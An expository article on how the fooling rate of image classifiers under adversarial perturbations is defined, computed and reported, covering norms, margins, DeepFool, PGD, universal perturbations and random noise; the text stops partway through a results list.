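# Fooling rate as a measure of classifier vulnerability: definitions, averages over random subspaces, and estimation

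## What is a fooling rate?

A classifier is a program that assigns each input one label from a fixed list, such as the name of the object in a photograph. An attacker can often change the label a neural network gives a photograph by altering the pixel values too slightly for a person to notice. Researchers call such an alteration an adversarial perturbation. The fooling rate is the fraction of inputs whose predicted label changes under a perturbation of limited size. For example, if a classifier labels 1,000 images before and after a perturbation is added, and 130 of them get a different label the second time, the fooling rate is 130/1,000, or 13%.

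In *Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, Chaubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2020) count an image toward the fooling rate when the model's prediction for the perturbed version differs from its prediction for the original. They don't use the correct label, although many other authors count errors against it instead.

A fooling rate can be very high. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, computed a single perturbation for each of six neural networks and added it to all 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. No pixel value changed by more than 10 units, yet the fooling rates ranged from 77.8% to 93.7%. They called this measure the "fooling ratio", and *A Survey On Universal Adversarial Attack* (2021) describes it as the most widely adopted metric for such shared perturbations.

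### Images, scores and decision regions

A digital image is a list of numbers, one for each pixel and colour channel. An image in MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, has 28 × 28 grey pixels and so 784 numbers. The usual ImageNet input has 224 × 224 pixels in three colours, or 3 × 224 × 224 = 150,528 numbers. An image with d numbers is a point in d-dimensional space, and if pixel values run from 0 to 1, the possible images fill a d-dimensional cube. A perturbation is also a list of d numbers, and adding it to an image coordinate by coordinate moves the point.

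The size of d itself seems to matter. In the experiments of *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026), label-changing perturbations became easier to construct as d grew. It is still unknown whether this is caused by the geometry of high-dimensional data or the architecture of neural networks.

A classifier computes a score for every label and picks the label with the largest score. When there are only two labels, one score f(x) is enough. The input x gets the positive label if f(x) is above zero and the negative label otherwise. *Origins of Low-Dimensional Adversarial Perturbations* (Dohmatob, Guo and Goibert, 2023) develops its theory of fooling rates for this two-label case, where the formulas are simplest.

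A decision region is the set of all points that receive the same label, and a decision boundary is the surface where two regions meet. A linear classifier has the score f(x) = w·x − b, where w is a fixed list of d weights, w·x is the sum of the products of matching coordinates, and b is a constant. Its boundary is flat, with one region on each side, while a neural network's boundary bends. A perturbation flips the label exactly when it moves the point into another region, so a fooling rate depends on how many inputs lie close enough to a boundary for a perturbation to move them across it.

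### Norms and the budget

"Within reach" calls for a measure of length, and there are several. For a perturbation δ with coordinates δ₁, …, δ_d, the common ones are

- the ℓ1 norm, ‖δ‖₁ = |δ₁| + … + |δ_d|;
- the ℓ2 or Euclidean norm, ‖δ‖₂ = √(δ₁² + … + δ_d²), which is the meaning of ‖δ‖ without a subscript;
- the ℓ∞ norm, ‖δ‖_∞, the largest of the absolute values |δ₁|, …, |δ_d|.

The ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ norms of a perturbation can differ greatly in high dimensions. Changing one coordinate by 1 gives a perturbation of length 1 in all three norms, but changing every coordinate of a 150,528-dimensional image by 0.01 gives an ℓ∞ norm of 0.01, an ℓ2 norm of about 3.9 and an ℓ1 norm of about 1,505.

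The budget ε is the largest perturbation the attacker may use, measured in the chosen norm. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues set it at 2,000 in the ℓ2 norm and 10 in the ℓ∞ norm. The average ImageNet validation image has an ℓ2 norm of about 50,000 and an ℓ∞ norm of about 250, so each budget is about 4% of the corresponding norm. The two budgets allow different perturbations. Changing all 150,528 coordinates by 10 stays within the ℓ∞ budget but gives an ℓ2 norm of about 3,880, nearly twice the ℓ2 budget. Changing some 60 coordinates by the full 255 stays within the ℓ2 budget but exceeds the ℓ∞ budget.

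### The gradient and the margin

How much budget does a flip take? The score and its slope give a first estimate. The gradient of f at x, written ∇f(x), is the list of the d rates at which the score rises as each coordinate increases on its own. Read as a vector, it points in the direction in which the score climbs fastest, and its length ‖∇f(x)‖ is the rate of climb in that direction. Dividing the height of the score by this rate estimates how far the point has to travel before the score falls to zero. Dohmatob and colleagues call the result the margin:

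m_f(x) = max(f(x), 0) / ‖∇f(x)‖.

The maximum with 0 gives a margin of zero to any input that already has the negative label, because the analysis covers only flips from the positive label to the negative one.

For a linear classifier, the margin is the exact distance to the boundary. The gradient of w·x − b is w at every point. Adding δ changes the score by w·δ, so by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality a perturbation of length ‖δ‖ can lower the score by at most ‖w‖‖δ‖. Lowering the score from f(x) to zero therefore takes a perturbation of length at least f(x)/‖w‖, which is the margin. The perturbation δ = −f(x)w/‖w‖² has exactly this length and brings the score to zero. *DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) gives this formula for the shortest flip, which moves the point onto the boundary at a right angle.

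If w = (3, 4), b = 5 and x = (3, 4), the score is 9 + 16 − 5 = 20 and ‖w‖ is 5, so the margin is 4. The formula gives δ = (−2.4, −3.2), which has length 4 and moves x to (0.6, 0.8), where the score is 1.8 + 3.2 − 5 = 0. A score of exactly zero counts as negative, so the label has flipped. Flips on a linear classifier can therefore be found without a search. Ignoring the limits on pixel values, the fooling rate among positive inputs at an ℓ2 budget of ε is the fraction of them whose margin is at most ε.

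When the boundary is curved, the margin only approximates the distance to it. Let the score be f(x) = (‖x‖² − 1)/2, so that the negative region is a ball of radius 1. A point at distance 2 from the centre lies 1 unit away from the ball, but its margin is 1.5/2 = 0.75. For a point at distance 1.1, the true distance is 0.1 and the margin is about 0.095, so the error shrinks near the boundary. The DeepFool algorithm handles curvature by iterating. It treats the classifier as linear at the current point, takes the step that would reach the boundary if that were true, and recomputes the gradient, repeating until the label changes. With more than two labels, it applies the same calculation to the difference between the current label's score and each other label's score, then moves toward the boundary it estimates to be nearest. The method is not guaranteed to find the smallest change that flips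 the label.

### Perturbations confined to a subspace

So far, a perturbation can point in any direction. Restricting it to a k-dimensional subspace V of the input space allows only perturbations formed by scaling and adding k fixed, independent directions. In the simplest case, only k of the d coordinates can change, but a direction can also be a pattern spread over the whole image.

The projection of a vector z onto V, written Π_V z, is the vector in V closest to z. If V allows changes only to chosen coordinates, projecting sets the others to zero. The part of z that projection removes is at right angles to V. For a linear classifier, therefore, only the part of w inside V helps an attacker who moves within V, and the shortest flip has length f(x)/‖Π_V w‖. This is the ℓ2 case of a lemma that Godfrey, Kvinge and colleagues (2023) prove for general norms in *How many dimensions are required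 to find an adversarial example?* In the example above, an attacker who can change only the first coordinate has Π_V w = (3, 0) and needs a perturbation of length 20/3, about 6.7, instead of 4. An attacker confined to the direction (4, −3), which is at right angles to w, cannot flip the label with a perturbation of any size.

On a real network, the success of perturbations can depend much more on some subspaces than on others of the same dimension. *Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions* (2026) reports a set of perturbations with a success rate of 28.01%. Removing the part of each finished perturbation that lay in a subspace computed from the network cut the rate to 9.20%, while removing the part in a random subspace of the same dimension cut it only to 25.42%.

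One practical reason to study confined perturbations is that an adversary may be able to change only part of the input. Godfrey and colleagues imagine a model with 500 input dimensions, of which an adversary is likely to reach only 50. This may happen when a system combines several sensors or kinds of data and some are easier to tamper with than others.

Another is the number of queries an attack needs. An attacker who can only submit inputs and read the outputs must estimate the gradient from changes in the output. Testing the coordinates of an ImageNet image one at a time would take about 150,000 queries for a single gradient. *Low Rank Adaptation for Adversarial Perturbation* (2026) points out that estimation is more efficient in a subspace of much lower dimension. Dohmatob and colleagues cite a search method called SimBA that perturbs as few as 1,665 randomly chosen coordinates of an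 ImageNet image, about 1.1% of the total, and succeeds more than 98.6% of the time. Such results led them to suspect that flips are common even in small subspaces.

### Searching for a flip

No formula gives the shortest perturbation that changes a neural network's label, so experimenters search for it, most often by projected gradient descent (PGD). In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) argued that PGD is the strongest attack that uses only gradients. PGD uses a loss, a number that grows as the classifier's output moves away from a given label. Starting from the original image or from a random point within the budget, PGD computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the input and takes a small step in the direction that raises the loss. If the perturbation now exceeds the budget, PGD replaces it with the nearest one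 within the budget. It repeats this for a fixed number of steps, and the experimenter then checks whether the label has changed. To search inside a subspace, Godfrey and colleagues describe the perturbation by its k coordinates in V and take the gradient with respect to those coordinates.

Any flip that PGD finds is real, but PGD can also miss flips that exist. Mądry and colleagues restarted the search from 100,000 random points around each of five images and found that the final losses clustered tightly. This suggests that further restarts would gain little, though they conceded that isolated points with higher loss could exist. Current practice is more cautious. *Robustness Meets Uncertainty* (2026) takes its main results from AutoAttack, a fixed battery of four attacks, and uses PGD runs of 20 and 100 steps to check whether the search has converged.

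### What must accompany the number

Readers can interpret a fooling rate of 13% only if they know which inputs it covers, which perturbations the attacker may use, how large those perturbations may be, and how the experimenter found them. Changing any of these can change the rate, even for the same classifier.

The denominator of a fooling rate depends on which inputs are counted. *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* (2026) computes success only over images that the model labels correctly before the attack, so two models tested on the same files can be scored on different images.

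The choice of norm used to limit perturbations can by itself reverse which of two classifiers appears more vulnerable. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found that under the ℓ2 budget, the network VGG-16 had a fooling rate of 90.3% and CaffeNet had 85.6%. Under the ℓ∞ budget, VGG-16 had only 78.3% and CaffeNet had 93.3%. It matters just as much whether all images share one perturbation or each gets its own, and whether the perturbation is confined to a subspace.

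Larger perturbation budgets ε flip more labels, and a ranking of models at one budget may not hold at another. In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) ranked models by the share of inputs they still labelled correctly under attack, then varied ε. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, 17 models moved by at least five places under the ℓ2 norm. On ImageNet, all ten models moved by at least two places under the ℓ∞ norm.

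The search method is the easiest of the four to overlook, because a weak search and a resistant classifier both produce a low fooling rate. In *Evaluating the Evaluators*, Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025) compared different implementations of APGD, a refinement of PGD. They scored each one by how closely it matched the best result from all the attacks in their benchmark, over the whole range of budgets. On CIFAR-10, one library's implementation scored 90.9% and another's scored 26%. They traced such gaps to details like the number of restarts and the choice of loss function, which an experimenter using a ready-made attack may never check.

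## Which inputs are counted, and what counts as a flip?

Some papers compare the classifier's label for the perturbed image with its label for the original image, while others compare it with the correct label. Papers also differ in whether they count images that the classifier mislabeled before the perturbation. These choices hardly matter for a very accurate classifier, but they can change the fooling rate by ten percentage points for one that mislabels a fifth of its images.

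### Four definitions

Let h(x) be the label the classifier gives to x, y the correct label, and x′ the perturbed input. The expression 1{…} equals 1 if the statement in braces is true and 0 otherwise.

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues count every change of prediction, over all N inputs:

(1/N) Σ 1{h(x′) ≠ h(x)}.

This formula doesn't use the correct label, so an experimenter can compute the fooling rate on unlabelled photographs. An image therefore counts as fooled even if the perturbation corrects the classifier's mistake. Xu and Singh (2022), in *Robust Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, measure the same quantity but call it the "universal adversarial success rate". They define an adversarial example as a misclassified point close to a correctly classified one, so a change from one wrong label to another can raise their success rate without meeting that definition.

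Dohmatob and colleagues count only inputs that the classifier itself puts in the positive class:

FR(V; ε) = P(X ∈ C_V^ε | X ∈ C′).

Here C′ is the set of inputs that the classifier labels positive, and C_V^ε is the set of points that some perturbation in the subspace V, of length at most ε, can move into the negative region. The perturbation can have length zero, so C_V^ε includes every point that is already negative. Conditioning on C′ excludes those points from the count. This definition doesn't use the correct labels either, and Dohmatob and colleagues remark that the distinction between predicted and correct labels is unimportant for classifiers that are already very accurate.

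This rate counts only flips from positive to negative. The two class names are treated as interchangeable, which is harmless in a theorem but can change a reported number. Suppose a classifier labels 900 inputs positive and 100 negative, and an attacker can flip 90 of the positives and 50 of the negatives. The one-way rate is 10% or 50%, depending on which class is called positive, while the rate over all inputs is 14%.

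A third definition counts only mistakes that the perturbation causes. Lemeire, Law and colleagues (2025), in *SAIPAS*, simulate an attacker who places metal reflectors around a military vehicle so that a classifier of radar images misidentifies it. They divide the number of images that go from right to wrong by the number that were right to begin with:

Σ 1{h(x) = y and h(x′) ≠ y} / Σ 1{h(x) = y}.

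They then compute this rate for each class of vehicle and average over the classes, so a rare class counts as much as a common one. If 90% of 900 tanks flip and 10% of 100 trucks do, the pooled rate is 82% but the class average is 50%. Lemeire and colleagues cite the universal-perturbation paper for the term "fooling rate", although that paper uses a different formula. They treat "attack success rate" as a synonym and "error rate" as the original name.

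Finally, Godfrey and colleagues measure error against the correct label over all inputs:

P(h(x′) ≠ y).

They call this adversarial success, and note in a footnote that the classifier need not have classified the unperturbed input correctly. *ASP* (2018) uses the same definition, giving "attack success rate" as one minus prediction accuracy. Readers can therefore infer very little about the formula from the name "attack success rate".

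### The same images under different definitions

Take 1,000 images, of which a classifier labels 800 correctly. An attacker perturbs all of them, with the following made-up results.

| Label before and after | Images | Any change | Correct inputs only | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right, still right | 500 | no | no | no |
| Right, then wrong | 300 | yes | yes | yes |
| Wrong, then a different wrong label | 60 | yes | left out | yes |
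| Wrong, then right | 20 | yes | left out | no |
| Wrong, same wrong label | 120 | no | left out | yes |
| Result | 1,000 | 380/1,000 = 38% | 300/800 = 37.5% | 480/1,000 = 48% |

The one-way rate is missing because it depends on which particular labels the images received, and the table doesn't record that.

The figures of 38% and 37.5% are close only by luck. Among the 200 images that were wrong at the start, 80 change label, and this 40% happens to be near the 37.5% for the correct ones. If none of the 200 had changed, the rate over all inputs would be 30%, and if all of them had, it would be 50%. In general, if e is the share of inputs that are wrong before the attack, s the flip rate among the correct inputs and c the rate of change among the wrong ones, then

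rate over all inputs − rate over correct inputs = e(c − s).

This gap cannot exceed e. The main radar classifier that Lemeire and colleagues attack has a test accuracy of 99.6%, so the fooling rates under the two definitions could differ by at most 0.4 percentage points on its test images, before any averaging over classes. For a network that misclassifies a quarter of its images, the limit is 25 percentage points.

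The error after the attack equals the error before it, plus the share of images that go from right to wrong, minus the share that go from wrong to right, which here is 20% + 30% − 2% = 48%. A reader who knows only the 48% and the original accuracy of 80% cannot work out the rate among correct inputs without knowing how many images went from wrong to right. If none did, the rate would be 280/800, or 35%. If all 200 wrong images did, it would be 480/800, or 60%.

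The range narrows if the attack is unlikely to turn a wrong answer into a right one. The PGD search that Godfrey and colleagues use should seldom do this, because it starts from the unperturbed image and raises the loss on the correct label. If such cases are negligible, the rate among correctly classified inputs is (E − e)/(1 − e), where e is the clean error and E is the error under attack. For a network with a clean error of 27%, an E of 60% would mean that the attack flipped about 45% of the images the network had classified correctly.

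The choice of definition can also reverse a comparison between classifiers. Suppose a second classifier labels 950 of the same 1,000 images correctly, the attack flips 399 of those, and the 50 misclassified images keep their labels. Its fooling rate among correctly classified inputs is 42%, worse than the first classifier's 37.5%, but its error under attack is 44.9%, better than the first classifier's 48%. The second classifier loses a larger share of its correct answers, but it starts with more of them and is still right more often under attack.

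Someone deciding whether to deploy a classifier where attacks are likely may care most about how often it will be wrong, which error under attack measures directly. For measuring vulnerability, though, error under attack seems the worst choice, because it also counts mistakes that the perturbation didn't cause.

### Setting the budget to zero

Evaluating a paper's formula at ε = 0, where x′ = x, quickly shows which kind of definition it uses. No prediction can change, so the rate over all inputs and the rate among correct inputs are both zero. The one-way rate is also zero, because C_V^0 is the negative region, which contains no positive inputs. Error against the correct label, however, equals the classifier's ordinary error rate.

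The ImageNet network in Godfrey and colleagues' experiments is a ResNet50 with a validation accuracy of 72.84%, so its adversarial success is about 27% before any perturbation. Their CIFAR-10 network starts at about 8% and their MNIST network at about 1%. Comparing the three networks at some small ε would mostly reflect that ImageNet is harder to classify than MNIST. Comparisons between subspaces on one network are safer, because every curve for that network starts at the same success rate on the same images.

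If a paper plots its rate against ε, readers can check the rate at ε = 0 without needing the formula. If it is well above zero, the rate includes errors that the attack did not cause.

### Targeted flips

The definitions so far count any new label as a flip. In a targeted attack, the attacker wants one particular label t, so only inputs with h(x′) = t count as successes. *UPSET and ANGRI* (2017) reports a "targeted fooling rate" and a "misclassification rate" separately, since an attack can fail to produce t and still cause a misclassification.

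The denominator should also pass the ε = 0 test by leaving out inputs that the classifier already labels t, since they would count as successes with no perturbation. With only two labels, this gives exactly the one-way rate of Dohmatob and colleagues, with the negative label as the target.

With more than two labels, an image can be flipped if the attack can move it to at least one other class. *One pixel attack for fooling deep neural networks* (2017) uses this to derive untargeted results from targeted ones. It counts how many target classes each image can be moved to, and images that can't be moved to any are failures of the untargeted attack. The average success rate per target isn't enough to determine the untargeted rate. CIFAR-10 has ten classes, so each image has nine possible targets. If the attack reaches each target on 10% of the images, the untargeted rate could be anywhere from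 10%, if the same images are flipped every time, to 90%, if different images are flipped for each target.

### Top-k fooling rates

ImageNet has 1,000 labels, and researchers often give a classifier credit if the correct label is among its five highest-scoring ones. A fooling rate can be relaxed in the same way. Mopuri, Shaj and Babu (2020), in *Adversarial Fooling Beyond "Flipping the Label"*, define the fooling rate at rank K as

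FR@K = (1/N) Σ 1{h(x) is not among the K highest-scoring labels at x′}.

At K = 1, the top-K fooling rate is the ordinary fooling rate. It cannot rise as K grows, because a label that has dropped out of the top five has also dropped out of first place. *AdvFoolGen* (2020) finds top-1 ratios that are always higher than its top-5 ratios. An attack with a top-5 fooling rate of 40% may therefore be more damaging than one with a top-1 rate of 60%, and readers may compare the rates wrongly if a paper omits K.

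The formula uses h(x), the label predicted before the attack. Replacing h(x) with the correct label y gives top-K error, which is above zero even at ε = 0 unless the classifier is perfect. In their experiments, Mopuri and colleagues use 10,000 correctly classified images, for which the two labels are the same.

### Does a flip to a near-synonym count?

An ordinary fooling rate counts every label change equally. About 12% of ImageNet's categories are dogs, and mistaking one breed for another is a much smaller failure than misreading a stop sign. Mopuri and colleagues argue that the fooling rate is a weak metric for this reason. In one example, seven attacks on the same photograph of a mixing bowl cause the network GoogLeNet to give it labels including "eggnog" and "viaduct". Pictures of eggnog usually contain a bowl, unlike pictures of viaducts, but both flips add the same amount to the fooling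 rate.

Ganeshan, Vivek and Babu (2019) raised a similar objection in *FDA* and proposed two measures based on ranks. They sort all the labels by score before and after the attack. The new label's old rank (NLOR) is the winning label's rank before the attack, and the old label's new rank (OLNR) is the original label's rank afterwards. If an attack changes the prediction from "hound" to "viaduct", which was ranked 700th, and "hound" falls to second, the NLOR is 700 and the OLNR is 2. They average each rank over the misclassified images.

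They tested four attacks on a set of 5,000 ImageNet-style images, changing no pixel value by more than 4. Three of the attacks were versions of PGD with different aims. The fourth was their own, called FDA, which disrupts the network's internal activations at every layer. These are the results for the network ResNet-152:

| Attack | Fooling rate | NLOR | OLNR |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, raising the strongest competing label | 99.60% | 5.12 | 21.84 |
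| PGD, lowering the original label | 99.50% | 20.62 | 247.22 |
| PGD, raising the least likely label | 88.15% | 593.64 | 89.58 |
| FDA | 97.69% | 412.52 | 380.04 |

FDA looks slightly weaker than two of its rivals by fooling rate alone. But the ranks show that it replaces the original label with a far less likely one and also pushes the original label far down the list. Ganeshan and colleagues designed both the measures and FDA, so it is not very surprising that FDA does well on them. The contrast in the first row does not depend on FDA, though. It shows that an attack can fool a network on nearly every image by promoting labels that were already ranked close behind the original.

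DeepFool, which searches for the nearest boundary, is the extreme case. In tests by Mopuri and colleagues, it almost always swapped the first and second labels, and it never pushed the original label below third place in 10,000 images. Its FR@K was therefore zero for K = 5 and above on all four networks they tested.

Whether those networks keep the original label in the top five depends on the attack. DeepFool stops as soon as the label changes, and the label across the nearest boundary is usually the one the network had ranked second. PGD continues past that point and pushed the original label much further down the ranking on the same four networks. The area under the FR@K curve was between 0.68 and 0.83 for PGD and only 0.02 for DeepFool. Rank-based measures thus depend heavily on the attack's objective and are better suited to comparing attacks than to comparing classifiers.

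A label's rank is also a poor guide to how close its meaning is to the original label's. Mopuri and colleagues found cases where DeepFool promoted the second-ranked label even though the two labels were unrelated in meaning, such as brain coral and jackfruit, which only look alike. They therefore added a measure that counts a flip only if the old and new labels have a similarity below 0.7 in WordNet, a database that arranges English words in a hierarchy. Of all pairs of ImageNet labels, 95% fall below this cut-off. DeepFool had a high fooling rate but did little damage by this measure, less than a simple one-step attack with a lower fooling rate.

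Whether flips between near-synonyms should count depends on what the rate is for. Mopuri and colleagues concede that a robust system should avoid every kind of flip. If the aim is to learn how close inputs lie to a decision boundary, these flips should count, because the boundary between two breeds of terrier is a decision boundary like any other. But counting them makes it harder to compare classifiers with different lists of labels. Merging all the dog breeds into one label "dog" removes the boundaries between them, so the fooling rate falls or stays the same, even though the network's scores don't change. Reporting the rate for both the full and the merged list shows how much of it comes from flips between similar labels, without requiring a similarity threshold.

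### What a paper has to report

Two fooling rates are comparable only if they use the same reference label, the same denominator and the same k, and if both are targeted or both untargeted. A paper should also state whether it pools all images or averages over classes. When a study compares classifiers on inputs they classify correctly, it is best to use only the images that all of them get right, because otherwise each classifier is tested on a different set of images.

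Publishing counts would easily fix most of this. Readers could compute the rate over all inputs, the rate over correct inputs and the error under attack from the original accuracy and the numbers of images that go from right to wrong, from wrong to right, and from one wrong label to another. Computing the class average requires the same counts for each class, and computing the one-way rate requires a table of predicted labels before and after the attack. An experimenter who has the correct labels can count all of these by storing each image's prediction before and after the attack.

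## Is the perturbation shared by all inputs, chosen for each, or drawn at random?

A fooling rate also depends on how the perturbation is chosen. An attacker may have to choose one perturbation before seeing any input, or may be free to choose a new one for each input. The perturbation may also be random noise, with no attacker. On the simple linear classifier described below, perturbations of the same length give a fooling rate of 34% when all inputs share one, 68% when the attacker chooses one for each input, and 1.1% when they are random.

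### Three rates

The fixed-vector fooling rate of a perturbation v is the fraction of inputs that change label when the attacker adds v to every one of them:

P(h(X + v) ≠ h(X)),

where X is a random input. A universal perturbation is a vector for which this fraction is large.

The noise fooling rate has the same formula, but v is a random vector drawn independently of the input and the classifier. Some authors report the complement of this rate. *Probabilistic Robustness in Medical Image Classification* (2026) defines probabilistic robustness as the chance that a prediction stays the same under a random perturbation, so a robustness of 98% means a noise fooling rate of 2%. Both numbers depend on the noise distribution. *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness* (2025) objects that earlier versions of the measure assume a particular distribution, although users rarely know the right one.

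The subspace fooling rate, FR(V; ε), lets the attacker look at each input before choosing a perturbation from the subspace V. Its formal definition uses the distance along V,

d_V(x) = the smallest ‖v‖ for which v is in V and x + v is in the negative region C.

If no perturbation in V can flip x, this distance is infinite. Dohmatob and colleagues show that their set C_V^ε contains exactly the points with d_V(x) ≤ ε, which gives

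FR(V; ε) = P(d_V(X) ≤ ε | X ∈ C′),

where C′ is the positive region, the class under attack. To count both classes, measure each input's distance to the region of the other label and drop the condition.

FR(V; ε) describes the best case for the attacker. It counts an input whenever some perturbation within the budget flips its label, however hard that perturbation would be to find, and the perturbation can be different for each input.

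### Why a shared vector cannot do better

No fixed vector v in V of length at most ε can have a higher fooling rate than FR(V; ε), as long as both rates cover the same inputs. If v flips any input x, then d_V(x) ≤ ‖v‖ ≤ ε, so x already counts toward FR(V; ε).

Noise does no better than a well-chosen fixed vector. The noise fooling rate is an average of fixed-vector rates, taken over all the vectors that the noise might produce, and an average cannot exceed the largest value in it. For noise that stays in V and within the budget,

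noise rate ≤ best fixed-vector rate ≤ FR(V; ε).

The last two rates can differ even when V has only one dimension. An attacker confined to the line through v can add v to one input, subtract it from another and add half of it to a third, whereas a universal perturbation has the same sign and length for all inputs. Dohmatob and colleagues treat one-dimensional subspaces as the case of universal perturbations, which is therefore not quite accurate.

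The length matters when a perturbation can overshoot. Suppose that, along v, there is a narrow negative region between 0 and 0.5, with one positive input at −0.1 and another at −0.9. No single shift flips both inputs, because the first needs a shift between 0.1 and 0.6 and the second needs one between 0.9 and 1.4. With a budget of 1, choosing a shift for each input from the one-dimensional subspace fools both, while the best fixed vector fools only one. A high FR(V; ε) for a one-dimensional V therefore doesn't guarantee that a universal perturbation with the same rate exists.

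Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues used an intermediate version when they retrained a network on perturbed images. They kept the direction of the universal perturbation fixed but scaled the perturbation for each image to the smallest size that fooled the network. They found that this led to less overfitting than adding the same vector to every training image.

### A linear example

The three rates are easy to calculate for a linear classifier with score f(x) = w·x, where w has length 1. Let the inputs have d = 784 coordinates, as in MNIST, each drawn independently from a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The budget is ε = 1, and flips in both directions count.

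The score w·X is a standard Gaussian for any direction of w, and the distance from x to the boundary is |w·x|. A typical input has length √784 = 28, so the budget is under 4% of that length.

If the attacker may choose any perturbation for each input, they can flip the label whenever the score lies between −1 and 1. This happens 68% of the time when the score follows a standard Gaussian distribution.

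A single shared vector v changes every score by the same amount, w·v, which is at most 1 in absolute value. The best choices are v = −w and v = w. The vector −w lowers every score by 1, which flips the inputs with scores between 0 and 1 (34% of the total) but moves the negative inputs further from the boundary. If the attacker could choose the sign for each input, using −w on the positive inputs and w on the negative ones, the fooling rate would double to 68%.

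This factor of two disappears under the one-way definition of Dohmatob and colleagues. Among the positive inputs, −w flips 68%, the same share as an attacker who chooses a perturbation for each input. A shared perturbation therefore looks half as strong as individually chosen ones if the rate counts both classes, but equally strong if it counts only one.

Random noise of length 1 fares far worse. The squares of its 784 coordinates add up to 1, so its component along any given direction, including w, has a typical size of √(1/784) = 1/28, or about 0.036. The noise therefore moves the score by only a few hundredths and flips only inputs that were already very close to the boundary. Treating the component along w as Gaussian, which is very accurate in 784 dimensions, gives a noise fooling rate of

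arctan(1/√d) / π = arctan(1/28) / π ≈ 1.1%.

| Perturbation | Fooling rate at ε = 1 | Limit for very large ε |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen for each input | 68% | 100% |
| Best single vector | 34% | 50% |
| Random noise of length ε | 1.1% | 50% |

The noise would need a length of about 51, nearly twice that of a typical input, to match the 34% fooling rate of the best single vector. It could not reach 68% at any length, because half of all random vectors push a given input away from the boundary.

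### Universal perturbations of image classifiers

A fixed vector can fool a classifier with many labels on well over 50% of inputs, as Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found on ImageNet. Their algorithm starts with a perturbation v = 0 and goes through a set of training images one by one. Whenever v fails to fool the network on an image, the algorithm uses DeepFool to find a small extra step that takes the perturbed image across a boundary, and adds this step to v. If v then exceeds the budget, the algorithm replaces it with the nearest vector within the budget. It repeats these passes until the fooling rate on the training images exceeds a target.

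They ran the algorithm on 10,000 training images, an average of ten per label. The resulting vectors fooled the networks almost as often on the validation images, which the algorithm had not used. For CaffeNet under the ℓ2 budget, the fooling rates on the two sets differed by 0.2 percentage points. Far fewer images can be enough for a lower fooling rate. With 500 images, one for every two labels, the vector for GoogLeNet still fooled that network on more than 30% of the validation set.

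The vectors also worked on other networks to some extent. The one computed for VGG-19 fooled each of the other five networks on more than 53% of the images. Retraining gave limited protection. Five more passes through a training set that included perturbed images lowered the fooling rate of a newly computed vector on VGG-F from 93.7% to 76.2%, but after a second round of this retraining the rate was 80.0%.

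One vector can fool a network on nine images out of ten, but can't exceed 50% in the linear example, probably in part because the network has many more labels. With two equally common labels, a push toward one of them doesn't change the label of the half of the inputs that already have it, whereas with 1,000 labels, few images already have any particular one. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found that their vector for GoogLeNet sent most images to a few "dominant" labels, although the algorithm wasn't instructed to target them. They suggest that these labels occupy large regions of the image space.

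On CaffeNet, random vectors of length 2,000 changed the label of only 10% of the validation images, compared with 85% for the universal perturbation of the same length. *Universal Adversarial Perturbations* estimates that a random vector would need a length of about 20,000 to fool the network on a typical image. This estimate multiplies the distance to the nearest boundary by √d, which implies a distance of only about 50. A perturbation chosen for each image would therefore change the label of most images at a length well below 2,000. The paper attributes the universal perturbation's success to similarities in the boundary's orientation near different images. Later work used these similarities to build universal perturbations from gradients.

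These experiments used networks from 2016 and earlier. Wang, Khosravy and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robust Universal Perturbation Attacks*, tested shared perturbations on two older networks and on ViT-B/16, a vision transformer, which divides an image into patches and processes them as a sequence. They searched with a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly recombines and mutates a population of candidate perturbations. After 64 rounds, accuracy on ImageNet had fallen as follows:

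| Network | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Correct images that became wrong (at least) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GoogLeNet | 69.8% | 40.6% | 42% |
| ResNet-50 | 76.1% | 30.9% | 59% |
| ViT-B/16 | 81.1% | 58.2% | 28% |

The last column is the drop in accuracy divided by the original accuracy. It is a lower bound on the fraction of originally correct images that became wrong, because some wrong images may have become right. The figures are not comparable with those of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, who counted all label changes and set a strict limit on perturbation size, whereas Wang and colleagues used a penalty that discourages large perturbations.

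The smaller effect on the transformer is consistent with *Generating Multi-view Adversarial Examples for Visual Geometry Grounded Transformer* (2026), which notes that universal perturbations designed for convolutional networks have shown limitations on vision transformers. Three networks are too few to show that transformers resist shared perturbations in general, and a search designed for transformers might find more effective ones.

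A shared perturbation can also fool a classifier with a more specialised task. *The Deployment Gap in AI Media Detection* (2026) attacked a detector of AI-generated images, changing only a band of each image. One perturbation caused the detector to classify about 35% of the fake images as real. Perturbations optimised for each image were more successful, as the inequality above requires when the search is strong enough.

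### Stable under noise, yet easily fooled

A developer who tests a classifier with random noise may conclude that it is robust, even if a tiny chosen perturbation would change the classification of almost every input. *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers* (Sutton, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) explains how this happens.

Take an input at distance m from a flat boundary, and add noise drawn uniformly from a ball of radius r, where r is at least m. The noise flips the label only if it lands in the cap of the ball that lies beyond the boundary. This cap fits inside half of a smaller ball, of radius √(r² − m²). In d dimensions, volume grows with the d-th power of the radius, so the chance of a flip is at most

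½ (1 − m²/r²)^(d/2).

With d = 784 and noise up to five times as long as the shortest perturbation that changes the label, the bound is less than one in ten million. An attacker who knows the right direction needs a perturbation of length only m. The number of random trials needed to find that direction grows exponentially with d, so random noise is a very inefficient way to search for adversarial perturbations.

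Sutton and colleagues tested this on real images. They trained a separate network for each pair of CIFAR-10 classes and found adversarial perturbations for about 90% of the test images. For every such image they then drew 2,000 random perturbations, with lengths up to a chosen multiple of the adversarial one. These are the shares of images for which at least one of the 2,000 changed the label to a wrong one:

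- up to twice the adversarial length, 0.17%;
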